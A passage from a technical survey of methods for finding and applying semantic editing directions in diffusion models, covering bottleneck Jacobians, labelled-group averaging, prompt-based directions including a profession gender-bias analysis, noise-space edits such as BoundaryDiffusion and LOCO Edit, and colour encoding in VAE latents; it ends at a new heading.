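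With too few joint directions or too many individual ones, an edit to open the eyes also changed the mouth and a hairband. The individual directions for different regions don't have to be at right angles to each other, so an edit to one region can still affect others even with good settings.

The team tested four edits on 5,000 photographs of faces. Their main measure, the region-of-interest ratio, divides the pixel change outside the chosen region by the change inside it, so a lower ratio means a more local edit.

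| Method | Close eyes | Smile | Red lips | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asyrp | 3.95 | 4.32 | 3.75 | 6.04 |
| Haas, whole-image Jacobian | 5.18 | 4.30 | 6.61 | 4.05 |
| Region Jacobian, not split | 3.66 | 3.62 | 4.32 | 3.53 |
| Region Jacobian, individual part | 2.87 | 2.73 | 3.26 | 3.07 |

The third row is close to Haas's masked method, so comparing the last two rows is the fairest way to measure what the split adds. The split lowered the ratio by 13 to 25%. Similarity to the original person, measured by a face-recognition network, averaged 0.73 with the split and 0.70 without it. Haas's whole-image method scored 0.69 and Asyrp scored 0.35.

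The ratio also depends on the size of the region. If every pixel changes equally, the ratio is √(95/5), or about 4.4, for a region covering 5% of the picture, and 3 for one covering 10%. A value of 2.87 could therefore describe a fairly local edit or one that changes nearly the whole picture evenly. Comparing methods on the same region is more informative than the values alone. None of the team's scores measures whether the eyes closed. The evidence for that is in example pictures, where Haas's method, as reimplemented by Kouzelis's team, didn't fully close them.

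Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Region-Based Image Editing of Denoising Diffusion Models*, proposed a simpler correction. They compute one Jacobian inside a rough box, J_m, and another outside it, J_u, then subtract the part they share:

J = J_m − (J_m · J_u) / (J_u · J_u) · J_u

The user only needs to draw the box. As with the other Jacobian methods, someone still has to look at the results to see whether a mouth direction produces a smile or a crooked mouth.

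### Directions from labelled samples

If the researcher already knows which attribute to change, labels avoid this search. To find a direction for glasses, Haas and colleagues generated faces, scored them with a pretrained classifier, and kept those with the highest and lowest scores for glasses. The direction is the average difference between the two groups' bottleneck activations:

v = (1/n) · Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

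Here h_i⁺ comes from a face with glasses and h_i⁻ from one without. The classifier covered 40 attributes, and a second model estimated head pose. Once the activations and scores are stored, finding a direction for another attribute takes almost no extra computation. The team found working directions for age, gender, glasses, smile and pose, and could apply several at once.

Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, use real labelled pictures instead of generated ones. They add a little noise to each picture, run the denoiser once, and record the activations, usually from the last encoder block before the bottleneck. They then train a predictor to separate the target class from the rest, find the activations its output is most sensitive to, and give those more weight in the next round. After several rounds, they edit along the directions the output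 is most sensitive to.

Wang and colleagues chose low noise after comparing two sets of linear probes on a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. At high noise, probes on noised photographs were near chance, while probes on activations recorded during generation could still predict the class of the finished picture. At low noise, the probes on photographs exceeded 80% accuracy, and directions found there remained similar at intermediate noise. They therefore use the learned direction only in the middle and late steps. In the early steps, they correct the noisy image itself, using simple statistics of the target class and the full dataset.

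According to a classifier, 96.6% of the pictures generated with both parts belonged to the requested class. A leading method that computes gradients at every step reached 77.1% and took 16 times as long. A classifier trained on noisy pictures reached 86.0%. The 96.6% figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't measure how well the activation direction works alone.

### Removing a second attribute by projection

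A direction from labelled groups includes everything that differs between them on average. If people with glasses are older than people without, the glasses direction will also add years. Haas and colleagues adapted a correction from work on GANs, which removes from one direction v_1 the part that lies along another, v_2:

v_corrected = v_1 − (v_1 · v_2 / ‖v_2‖²) · v_2

Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, the first for gender and the second for smiling. Women make up 80% of the smiling group and 40% of the other group. If the gender direction is v_gender = (1, 0), this gap of 40 percentage points puts 0.40 of it into the smile direction, which might be v_smile = (0.40, 0.92). The dot product of the two is 0.40, and v_gender has length 1, so the correction gives

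(0.40, 0.92) − 0.40 · (1, 0) = (0, 0.92)

The new direction changes the smile without changing the gender. To remove several attributes, Haas's team puts their directions into the columns of a matrix V and computes

v = [I − V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ] · v_0

The inverse in the middle prevents the parts that the unwanted directions share from being subtracted twice.

To test the correction, the team edited 100 generated faces with each direction, repeated this ten times with new samples, and used CLIP to measure the changes in five attributes. The table gives the change in the intended attribute and the largest change in any of the other four.

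| Edit | Intended change, before | Largest side effect, before | Intended change, after | Largest side effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | Gender, 0.31 | 0.24 | Glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | Age, 0.68 | 0.38 | Hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | Gender, 0.66 | 0.59 | Glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | Age, 0.58 | 0.39 | Smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | Gender, 0.66 | 0.44 | Smile, 0.13 |

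Before the correction, three of the five directions changed another attribute more than the intended one. Afterwards, all five changed their intended attribute most. But the glasses direction's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, although hats were among the attributes projected out. The age direction's effect on glasses fell only from 0.40 to 0.38. Gender edits also became much weaker.

Two directions can be at right angles in the bottleneck and still affect the same attribute in the picture. The two-dimensional example worked only because v_gender contained nothing but gender. If the two groups in that sample are equally large, two-thirds of the women smile but only a quarter of the men do. A gender direction computed from the sample would be (1, 0.38), which includes some smiling. Projecting it out of v_smile gives about (−0.26, 0.67). The resulting edit weakens the smile by more than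 a quarter and shifts gender in the opposite direction, even though every label is correct and every effect is linear.

Balancing the groups avoids this problem. If both have the same share of women, the average difference in the example is (0, 0.92), and there's nothing to project out. Haas's team did something similar when they computed directions for happiness, sadness and surprise from photographs of 100 people. Each person appeared with a neutral face and with the target expression, so age, gender and identity largely cancelled out.

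Neither balancing nor projection can correct a biased classifier. If it treats long hair as a sign that someone is a woman, its gender direction will include hair length, and removing that direction will also affect hair. Researchers also have to know about an unwanted attribute before they can remove it. Both corrections are linear, although the denoiser is nonlinear. *CASL* notes that increasing an edit's strength often alters identity, background or lighting along with the target attribute. A direction that seems to change only that attribute at low strength therefore needs testing at the strength people will use.

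### Training directions to be distinguishable

Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, train a set of directions without any labels. The idea is that directions with clearly different effects may also be meaningful ones. Each round of training works like this:

1. Generate a picture from random noise.
2. Pick one of K directions and a strength s at random, and generate the picture again from the same noise with that shift at the early steps.
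3. Give both pictures to a second network, the reconstructor, which has to predict the direction and the strength.
4. Update the directions and the reconstructor together to improve its predictions.

The shifts come from the same kind of small network as Asyrp's, with a separate output for each direction. This setup allows a shortcut in which every picture becomes a meaningless pattern that identifies the direction. That happened on handwritten digits when the only safeguard was a penalty on pixel changes. The team added a GAN-style discriminator to tell shifted pictures from unshifted ones, and trained the directions to fool it.

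Training is computationally demanding because the reconstructor works on finished pictures, so the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Ordinary training ran out of memory on 24-gigabyte graphics cards with only 20 steps, even for 32×32 pictures of digits. The team saved the noisy image from each step and recomputed one step at a time. This kept memory use constant, though the main experiments still used eight cards.

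To measure interpretability, two people judged each direction on eight pictures, each shown at nine strengths. A direction passed only if the change was smooth, consistent across the pictures and easy to interpret.

| Pictures | Directions trained | Reconstructor accuracy | Judged interpretable | FID, unshifted to shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 77% | 52% | not reported |
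| Anime faces | 128 | 85% | 36% | 8.96 to 9.21 |
| Photographs of faces | 256 | 93% | 28% | 15.79 to 16.70 |
| Dogs | 256 | 87% | 31% | 13.24 to 12.65 |

On photographs of faces, the reconstructor identified the right direction 93% of the time, compared with 0.4% by chance, but people found only 28% of the 256 directions interpretable. The FID hardly changed, so broken pictures don't explain the gap. Some directions combine attributes, such as the thickness and width of a digit, which a network can recognise as easily as a single attribute. The team also deliberately trained more directions than the number of attributes it expected to find. Still, about 70 directions were interpretable, more than a researcher is likely to find by browsing principal components. High reconstructor accuracy shows that the directions differ, but people still have to find the useful ones and name them.

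### Naming directions with prompts

In a text-to-image model, a prompt can name the concept. In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) recorded Stable Diffusion's bottleneck activations for pairs of prompts with the same starting noise. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's removes much of what the noise contributed, and averaging over several noise samples removes more.

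Activations from ordinary generation were too inconsistent across steps for this, so the team added a small set of weights that turns Stable Diffusion into a latent consistency model, which learns to jump from a noisy latent to a clean one in a single step. The team kept only the activations from the first step.

Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, extended the work to SDXL and to more kinds of prompt. One use is to test which gender a profession defaults to. They compare the activations h_0 for a neutral prompt, such as one about a doctor, with those for female and male versions, h_f and h_m:

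Δ = d(h_f, h_0) − d(h_m, h_0)

Here d is the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way. A positive Δ means the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. To check the result, the team generated pictures from the neutral prompts and had CLIP classify the people in them as men or women. CLIP was right on 96% of the 1,800 pictures that they also labelled by hand.

| Profession | Stable Diffusion 1.5: Δ | Classified as women | SDXL: Δ | Classified as women |
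|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% | 0.0107 | 60% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% | 0.0185 | 3% |
| Lawyer | 0.0145 | 25% | 0.0398 | 10% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% | 0.0371 | 23% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% | 0.0917 | 0% |

Across all ten professions tested, the correlation between Δ and the share of women is −0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL. Δ therefore tends to be larger for professions with fewer women in the pictures, but it can mislead about a single profession. Chefs have a smaller Δ than doctors in both models, yet far fewer of the chefs in the pictures are women. SDXL produced a smaller share of women than Stable Diffusion 1.5 in eight of the ten professions, which is better evidence of a stronger bias than its larger Δ values. SDXL's bottleneck has a different size, and distances in it may span a different range, so larger values don't by themselves show a stronger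 bias.

The prompts also need checking, because several of the "neutral" ones contain "his" or "her", including a lawyer at "his desk" and a teacher with "her students". The results also depend on the wording. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, values from "man" and "woman" correlated at 0.92 with those from "male" and "female", but the correlation was only 0.72 for "Mr." and "Ms.". In SDXL, it was 0.50 for titles and 0.62 for first names. A name such as Sarah also suggests an age and a culture, so the direction it produces mixes gender with both.

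The same vectors can edit pictures. Adding the activations for "a portrait of a woman" and subtracting those for "a portrait of a man" turned a picture of a king into one of a queen. Zeng and colleagues also applied such directions to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the consistency weights, and the gender changed as intended. The evidence for both results is a few example pictures. A new prompt takes about 1.1 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.3 seconds on SDXL, with no training.

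The team also grouped the activations for 24,700 captions of food pictures. One group contained square dishes and another rectangular plates, which they took as a sign that the model gives geometry a lot of weight. But these activations come from the first step, when the latent is pure noise, so the groups may partly reflect the captions' wording. Grouping the text encoder's output in the same way would show how much the bottleneck adds.

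*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that bottleneck activations don't cluster well by meaning. It trains a network to project them into CLIP's image space and looks for groups there. This finding is compatible with that of Zeng and colleagues, who also found ordinary activations hard to use and therefore switched to the consistency model.

### Choosing a method

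For a known attribute with a reliable classifier, averaging over balanced groups is the simplest place to start. Prompts are quicker in a text-to-image model, but it's worth trying several wordings and keeping only the effects they share. Label-free methods make more sense for finding out what a model can vary, or for small movements that no classifier covers.

| Method | Labels needed | Global or local edits | Who names the direction | Main failure |
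|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | None | Mostly global | The researcher, by looking | Hard to interpret when the pictures aren't aligned |
| Jacobian at the bottleneck | None; a mask is optional | Mostly local | The researcher, by looking | Many candidates, and changes outside the target region |
| Joint and individual parts | None, but needs regions | Local | The researcher, by looking | Changes spread if the numbers of directions are badly chosen |
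| Average of labelled groups | Yes, often from a classifier | Either, depending on the label | The labels | Includes any attribute that differs between the groups |
| Shift and reconstruct | None | Mostly global | The researcher, by looking | Costly training, and most directions on faces are hard to interpret |
| Pairs of prompts | None | Whatever the prompts describe | The prompts | The wording brings in other attributes |

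## Finding directions in the noisy image itself

Editing at the bottleneck means changing activations inside the U-Net at every editing step. The noisy image x_t can be edited from outside the network by running the sampler to a chosen step, adding a vector to x_t, and letting the run finish. This also works for denoisers with no bottleneck, but it is hard to find a vector that changes the picture's content without spoiling the picture.

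### Why a fixed vector can spoil the picture

A denoiser learns only from pictures with noise added by the forward equation, and these occupy a very small part of X-space. The starting noise for a 256×256 colour picture has d = 196,608 independent values, each with variance 1. Its length is therefore close to

√d = √196,608 ≈ 443.4

and nearly every sample falls within 2 of this figure. A fixed vector is almost perpendicular to a given noise sample, so adding one of length 100 gives an input of length √(443.4² + 100²), or about 454.5. The denoiser practically never meets an input that long at this step in training.

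Distances between noisy images also depend little on content. Two independent noise samples are about 627 apart (√2 times 443.4), whether they produce two smiling faces or one smiling and one frowning. The same is nearly true halfway through the run, at step 500 of 1,000 on the common linear schedule, where α_t is about 0.08. If two pictures typically differ by 0.5 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1, and receive independent noise, the difference between the pictures accounts for about 1% of the squared distance between the noisy versions.

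Real photographs bring a further problem. *Boundary Guided Learning-Free Semantic Control with Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared the average length of fresh noise with that of noise found by DDIM inversion.

| Pictures | Fresh noise | Inverted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 64×64 | 110.8 | 95.1 |
| Buildings or rooms, 256×256 | 443.4 | 430.9 |
| Animal faces, 256×256 | 443.4 | 438.1 |

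The noise vector obtained by inverting a photograph is too short even before editing. The deterministic sampler can regenerate the photograph from it almost perfectly, but small changes to the vector often produced badly distorted pictures, even though the same sampler gave smooth transitions between samples of fresh noise. Zhu's team calls this the distance effect and found that a sampler with some randomness reduces it.

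### What the starting noise fixes

x_T determines the finished picture if the sampler is deterministic, but only a distribution of possible pictures if it is random. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this distinction to define two geometries for the noise. With a random sampler, noisy images from later steps determine more of the picture. *MagicMix* (2022) relies on an earlier finding that several random runs from the same intermediate x_t share a layout. A researcher who edits x_T therefore needs a deterministic sampler, at least until the last steps, to know that the edit caused the change.

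Linear interpolation between two noise samples is a poor way to move between their images, because the midpoint of two independent samples has half the normal variance and a length of about 314 instead of 443. Slerp, which Jeong's team used at the bottleneck, keeps the length at 443 by giving two perpendicular samples a weight of 0.707 each at the midpoint, instead of 0.5. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) also models the noise as lying on a sphere, and reports that this choice matters in its training method.

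Slerp doesn't remove the distance effect, because a blend of two inverted samples of length 431 still has a length of about 431. Even the right length doesn't guarantee a sensible sequence of pictures, which depends on how the denoiser responds to each blend.

### Crossing a boundary once

Zhu's team developed an editing method, BoundaryDiffusion, that needs labelled pictures but no training of neural networks. It uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two labelled groups. An edit works like this:

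1. Take about 100 photographs with labels for an attribute, such as smiling.
2. Invert each photograph to step 500 of 1,000.
3. Fit one SVM to the noisy images and another to their bottleneck activations.
4. Invert the photograph to be edited to the same step, and move it once towards the desired side of each boundary.
5. Denoise the result, using some randomness to limit distortion.

For the noisy image, the boundary is the set of points where w · x + b = 0, and the edit moves perpendicular to it:

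edited x_t = x_t + s · w / ‖w‖

According to Zhu and colleagues, fitting an SVM takes about a second, compared with about 30 minutes of training per attribute for Asyrp or DiffusionCLIP. Preparing the data takes longer, since inverting 100 photographs at 40 steps per photograph requires about 4,000 runs of the denoiser. For an attribute with no labels, such as "red brick wall church", the user first generates examples with a text-to-image model.

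The code that Zhu and colleagues released applies both boundaries in the same edit. *CASL*, which used the method as a baseline, also describes both boundaries. Good results therefore don't show how well the boundary in x_t works alone. Running the edit with each boundary separately would show this.

**Choosing the noise level.** Zhu's team looked for the "mixing step", where the noise has largely turned into the data distribution. They measured how much the average length of x_t changed over each 100 steps. Starting from fresh noise with a random sampler, the change was 0.75 at step 700, 1.98 at step 600 and 4.63 at step 500. The change rose at about the same point with a deterministic sampler and with inverted photographs, so they chose step 500.

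The forward equation predicts much of this rise without any reference to content. If m is the average squared pixel value, the expected length is about

√(d · (1 − α_t · (1 − m)))

With m = 0.5 and the linear schedule, a 256×256 picture's length should change by about 2 between steps 700 and 600, by 6 over the next 100 steps, and by 13 over the 100 after that. The change keeps growing after step 500, so its growth doesn't identify that step. Better reasons to choose step 500 are that Zhu's team found edits there more effective and that it is close to step 513, where Asyrp stops editing smiles. For another model, fitting boundaries at several noise levels and comparing the edited pictures would be sensible.

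**Judging whether the attribute is separable.** With 196,608 dimensions and 100 training pictures, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two groups, even if the labels are random, so perfect separation of those pictures is not evidence of a real boundary. Zhu and colleagues describe their boundaries as clear, and in their instructions they judge a boundary by its accuracy on separate test pictures. They also note that some attributes may need a different number of pictures. Their example uses 100 test pictures. If half of them show smiles, guessing scores 50% with a standard error of 5 points, so a score below about 60% is weak evidence of any boundary.

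**Choosing the distance.** The example command tries values of s from −150 to 150, while *CASL* used −500 to 500. *ColorwAI* (2024), which applies the method to textile colours, describes the direction as orthonormal, so it has length 1. By the formula above, a noisy image at step 500 has a length of about 435, and a perpendicular move of 150 would increase it to about 460. The SVM direction is fitted only to separate the labels, so a large move may produce inputs unlike those the denoiser was trained on, and every strength needs a check for distortion.

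### Measuring a step by its effect on the bottleneck

A different remedy is to replace pixel distance with a more meaningful measure. Kwon's team had found that the same bottleneck shift has much the same effect on different pictures, which suggests that ordinary distances are more useful there. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, used this to measure a small step v in x_t by how far it moves the bottleneck activations:

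size of v = ‖J v‖, where J = ∂h_t / ∂x_t

Geometers call this a pullback metric because it carries a measure of distance from one space back to another. In a toy case with two pixels and two activations, if J = diag(3, 0.1), a step of length 1 along the first axis moves the activations by 3, and the same step along the second moves them by 0.1. Both steps have the same length in pixel space, but the first has 30 times the effect on the bottleneck. A diagonal step of length 1 moves the activations by about 2.12, nearly all of it due to the first axis.

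The directions with the largest effect, which are the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian J, are the best candidates for editing. Park's team found them by power iteration, which Haas's team also used for the Jacobian from the bottleneck to the output. In their second paper, from July 2023, Park and colleagues report that finding 50 directions for one picture takes 3 to 4 minutes on an RTX 3090 graphics card, and finding three takes about 10 seconds.

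To edit a photograph, they invert it, denoise it to the chosen step, and change x_t once. Adding v directly sometimes produced noisy pictures, so the July paper passes the step through the denoiser first:

edited x_t = x_t + γ · [ε_θ(x_t + v) − ε_θ(x_t)]

This gave similar edits with fewer artefacts, especially in Stable Diffusion, though the team could not explain why. In models without text input, the edits changed attributes such as age, species and facial expression.

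As a control, the team added a random vector to x_t, which degraded the picture. When they first projected the vector onto the 50 leading directions, it changed properties such as pose without the distortion. On average, only about 1.6% of a random vector's length lies within 50 of 196,608 dimensions, so an unprojected step is almost entirely outside the directions that affect the bottleneck most. By contrast, random shifts at the bottleneck had barely changed the faces in Kwon's experiments. These comparisons rest on example pictures, but they suggest that random edits do more damage at x_t than at the bottleneck.

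Identity also seems harder to preserve. When Park's team used a prompt describing a pose or an action to find directions in Stable Diffusion, the edit sometimes changed who or what was in the picture. In face images, adding a beard turned a woman into a man, probably because few women in the training photographs have beards.

### Reusing directions, and how they change over the steps

A direction found for one picture may not suit another, because J depends on x_t. Park's team moves it through the bottleneck:

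1. Multiply the direction v by the first picture's J, to get the change it causes in the activations.
2. Project that change onto the leading bottleneck directions of the second picture.
3. Find the step in the second picture's x_t that produces the projected change.

Suppose the second picture in the toy case has J = diag(1.5, 0.1). The first direction still works there, but the step must be twice as long.

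This transfer worked well at step 1,000 and poorly at step 600. To explain the difference, the team compared the sets of leading directions for 15 pictures. They measured the angles θ_k between two sets and combined them into a distance, √(θ_1² + θ_2² + …), which is 0 when both sets span the same space. The average distance was smallest in pure noise and grew as the pictures formed.

In pure noise, the directions from different pictures overlapped enough to be averaged. For each leading direction in one picture, the February paper finds the closest match in the others, averages the matches at the bottleneck, and converts the result into a step for each new x_t. The averaged directions consistently rotated faces, changed age or made dogs more or less furry. In Stable Diffusion, each prompt had its own set of directions, including one that zoomed out.

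Averaging becomes harder later in denoising because no small group of directions dominates. About 25 directions cover a fixed share of the bottleneck's response in pure noise, but covering the same share at step 250 takes about 100.

The directions also become finer. Early ones are blurry patterns that change hair length or breed, while those from the middle of the run change wrinkles, make-up or expression. A frequency analysis of the vectors showed the same shift from broad patterns to fine detail. Broad edits in Stable Diffusion therefore call for early steps, but directions found at step 1,000 caused sudden, drastic changes in most pictures other than landscapes, so the team mostly edited at steps 700 and 600.

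Park's team used the same angles to compare routes between two noisy images. They divided each route into 30 segments and added up how much the leading directions turned from one segment to the next. The table gives averages for 50 pairs of faces.

| Route | Total turning (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.29 |
| Slerp | 7.69 |
| Repeated small steps, transferred through the bottleneck | 5.98 |

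Slerp is better than a straight line, as the lengths suggest, but it isn't the smoothest route. The last route has an advantage, however, because it is built from the same leading directions that the score uses. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) continues this work with a distance measure for the noise space that also comes from a pretrained model without further training.

### Editing through the clean-image estimate

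A step that changes the bottleneck a lot doesn't necessarily change the picture a lot, since information also flows through the skip connections. LOCO Edit, the method in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024), measures the effect on the clean-image estimate directly:

J = ∂P_t / ∂x_t

The LOCO paper studied this Jacobian's rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that change the estimate noticeably. With t running from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, the rank was below 10% of the number of pixel values between t = 0.2 and t = 0.7, and close to 100% near t = 0 and t = 1. The pattern held for a U-Net and for transformers, so it doesn't depend on a bottleneck. The rank is low only relative to the number of pixel values, since 10% of the values in a 256×256 picture is still almost 20,000 directions.

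A single direction shows why most of them drop out. Suppose that clean pictures vary along it with variance λ. For the best linear denoiser, moving x_t by 1 along this direction changes the clean-image estimate by √α_t · λ / (α_t · λ + 1 − α_t) and the noise estimate by √(1 − α_t) / (α_t · λ + 1 − α_t). With α_t = 0.5, this gives:

| Direction in the picture | Change in noise estimate | Change in clean-image estimate |
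|---|---|---|
| Broad shape, λ = 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fine detail, λ = 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.014 |

The clean-image estimate responds 50 times more strongly to changes in broad shape than to changes in fine detail, so a few broad-shape directions dominate its Jacobian. The noise estimate responds more strongly to fine detail, because the denoiser treats nearly all changes in it as noise. The leading directions of ∂ε_θ/∂x_t are therefore poorly suited to finding changes in content. Haas's method avoids this problem because it keeps x_t fixed.

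The LOCO paper proves that if images lie in a few low-dimensional flat subspaces, the rank can't exceed the combined dimension of those subspaces at any noise level. The paper acknowledges that this proof doesn't explain the high rank near pure noise. One possible cause is that converting the noise estimate into P_t multiplies small errors by a large number there.

The team also found the estimate to be nearly linear in x_t. At t = 0.7, they compared P_t after a step of length up to 40 with the prediction P_t + λ · J v, where λ is now the length of the step and v its direction. The two had similar lengths and pointed in almost the same direction. At t = 0, the error was much larger. However, these scores compare whole estimates, which consist mostly of the unchanged picture. If the estimate has length 200 and the prediction adds a perpendicular change of 5, their cosine similarity would be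 0.9997 even if the step had no effect on the estimate. Comparing only the changes would be a stricter test.

Linearity allows the editor to make the whole change at one step, usually between t = 0.5 and t = 0.7. To edit one region, LOCO uses a mask:

1. Compute the leading directions of the Jacobian for the pixels inside the mask, and choose one, v.
2. Compute the five leading directions for the pixels outside it, and put them in the columns of V_out.
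3. Remove the part of v that lies along them: v_local = (I − V_out V_outᵀ) · v.
4. Add a multiple of v_local to x_t, and finish denoising.

If v = (0.8, 0.6) and the outside pixels respond only to the second axis, v_local is (0.8, 0), which leaves those pixels unchanged. In practice, many weaker directions also affect the outside pixels, so removing five directions still lets those pixels change. For text-to-image models, a prompt can supply the direction. The software takes the difference between the clean-image estimates with and without an editing phrase, such as "with glasses", and multiplies it by Jᵀ to obtain a step in x_t.

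Human raters judged whether each edit changed the target and preserved the rest. LPIPS measures how much the picture changed overall.

| Method | Local edit succeeded | Edit transferred to other pictures | LPIPS | Time to find the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO Edit | 80% | 91% | 0.08 | 79 seconds |
| Blended Diffusion (text and a mask) | 55% | not possible | 0.03 | 120 seconds |
| Asyrp | 47% | 58% | 0.22 | 475 seconds |
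| Jacobian of the noise estimate | 37% | 24% | 0.13 | 44 seconds |
| Park's method | 32% | 14% | 0.16 | 8 seconds |
| NoiseCLR (trained on 100 pictures) | 32% | 66% | 0.14 | 1 day |

LOCO has a large advantage on local edits, but only LOCO and Blended Diffusion restrict the edit to a region. The comparison with Park's method therefore reflects both the choice of Jacobian and the mask. Blended Diffusion has the best LPIPS partly because it sometimes fails to make the requested change.

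The methods are easy to confuse because most of them take the leading singular vectors of a Jacobian. The table shows what each Jacobian maps from and to. The last row describes the geometry that *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* defines for a deterministic sampler.

| Jacobian | From | To | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haas's method | Bottleneck h_t | Noise estimate, with x_t fixed | Edits must reach inside the U-Net |
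| Park's method | Noisy image x_t | Bottleneck h_t | A large change at the bottleneck may not be a large change in the picture |
| LOCO Edit | Noisy image x_t | Clean-image estimate P_t | Low rank and near-linearity hold only over part of the run |
| LOCO's comparison method | Noisy image x_t | Noise estimate | Favours directions that the denoiser treats as noise |
| Whole deterministic sampler | Starting noise x_T | Finished image x_0 | Derivatives must pass through every step |

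### Borrowing directions from a GAN

*GeoNaviDiff* edits in the bottleneck again, but like this work on noisy images, it stays on a sphere and adapts the direction to each picture. It takes its directions from StyleGAN, where individual controls can change one attribute without affecting others much. StyleGAN reproduces real photographs less faithfully than a diffusion model, so the method uses it only to define the edit.

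For each training photograph, the software makes a StyleGAN copy and an edited version of that copy. It adds the same noise to all three pictures and records their bottleneck activations, each scaled to length 1. The rotation from the copy's activations to the edited version's represents the edit. The software transfers this rotation to the photograph's activations. It then trains a network, the Navigator, to predict the transferred rotation ξ from the StyleGAN control, the step and the photograph's activations.

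Measuring the rotation between the matched copies means that an edit of zero strength gives zero rotation. Measuring from the photograph to the edited copy would be simpler, but it would include StyleGAN's copying errors, so even a zero-strength edit would change the picture.

During editing, the Navigator needs no StyleGAN picture of the result. If p is the photograph's bottleneck vector scaled to length 1, the new vector is

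p_new = cos(‖ξ‖) · p + sin(‖ξ‖) · ξ / ‖ξ‖

The software then restores the original length. A straight shift at right angles to h and half its length would make h 12% longer, and Jeong's team had already found that such mismatches with the skip connections cause artefacts. Park's team treated the bottleneck as flat, which gives nearly the same result for small edits. A straight step as long as the arc of a 10° turn makes the vector only 1.5% longer, but the increase is 27% for a 45° turn.

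The software also denoises an unedited copy of the photograph in parallel and calculates every rotation from that copy, so errors from earlier steps don't affect later predictions. This made strong edits more stable in the team's example pictures.

On face photographs, *GeoNaviDiff* had the best FID at 26.8, compared with 52.6 for the next best method and 53.9 for Asyrp. It also scored best for smoothness and for keeping changes separate, and it led on animals and cars. But the comparison didn't include BoundaryDiffusion, LOCO Edit or Park's method, so it doesn't show whether the bottleneck is a better place to edit than x_t. The method also needs a StyleGAN trained on the same kind of picture, and can transfer only attributes that this GAN already controls.

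## Reading and editing compressed latents

Papers on latent diffusion models use "the latent" for three arrays of the same shape: the autoencoder's clean code z_0, the noisy latent z_t and the noise estimate ε_θ(z_t, t). A finding about one may not hold for the others. For example, the decoder usually gives a better preview from P_t, the model's estimate of z_0, than from z_t. Newer models such as FLUX mix z_0 with noise n as z_t = (1 − s) · z_0 + s · n and predict the velocity v = n − z_0, which gives P_t = z_t − s · v.

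### What the autoencoder keeps

The autoencoder learns to reproduce pictures, with extra losses that favour a realistic appearance. Another term pulls the codes towards a bell curve, but *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its weight as only about one-millionth. The code therefore has to preserve what the decoder needs to redraw the picture, mainly layout, colour and texture.

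This training does not reward the encoder for making the subject of the picture easy to read. Suppose c is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and b is 1 for a bright background and −1 for a dark one. An encoder could store b and the product c · b. The decoder can recover c exactly by multiplying the two, so reconstruction would be just as good as if the encoder had stored c directly, but no straight line separates the cats from the dogs.

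In *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models*, Liu, Wang and Sun (2026) trained a linear probe on the codes of an autoencoder that had learned only to reconstruct. The probe reached 5.74% accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing but far below the 84% from a pretrained image encoder. Training only for reconstruction may also explain why Chen's autoencoder probes were weak at reading depth.

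### Colour in the latent channels

Colour is much easier to find. In *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) encoded 300 flat-colour images and averaged each code over its positions, leaving one number for each of the four channels. Three principal components explained 99.8% of the variance. The first drew mostly on channels 1 and 2 and correlated with brightness at 0.72. The other two drew mostly on channels 3 and 4 and arranged the hues in a circle, with green opposite magenta and blue opposite orange.

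The team then encoded 80 grey patterns, set some channels to zero and decoded the result. By structural similarity, channel 1 alone recovered 72% of the improvement that all four channels gave over an empty code, and channel 4 alone recovered 56%. Channel 4 therefore seems to carry shape as well as colour. But these percentages are not very reliable, because even the full code scored only 0.49 out of 1. By mean squared error, channel 3 alone reproduced the patterns better than all four channels together, which is odd for a trained autoencoder.

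An earlier analysis, *Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise* (2024), approximated the colour conversion in Stable Diffusion v1.5 with two matrices. It concluded that all four channels contribute to colour and that colour is independent of spatial detail. Santamaria and colleagues found that this independence holds only for small changes. They tested the autoencoders of five models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2, by adding a constant to one channel at every position and decoding the result. Small constants changed only the colour, while large ones also altered edges and textures. Channels rarely corresponded one-to-one with colours, and two channels could both turn a picture green.

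The team also fitted a linear approximation to each encoder, using a million small patches of natural images. Light–dark patterns and pairs of opposing colours had the strongest effect on the code. Removing the correlations between colour values in natural images also produces a brightness axis and two axes of opposing colours. Efficient compression of such images therefore favours similar axes, even without any instruction about colour.

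### Reading and changing colour during generation

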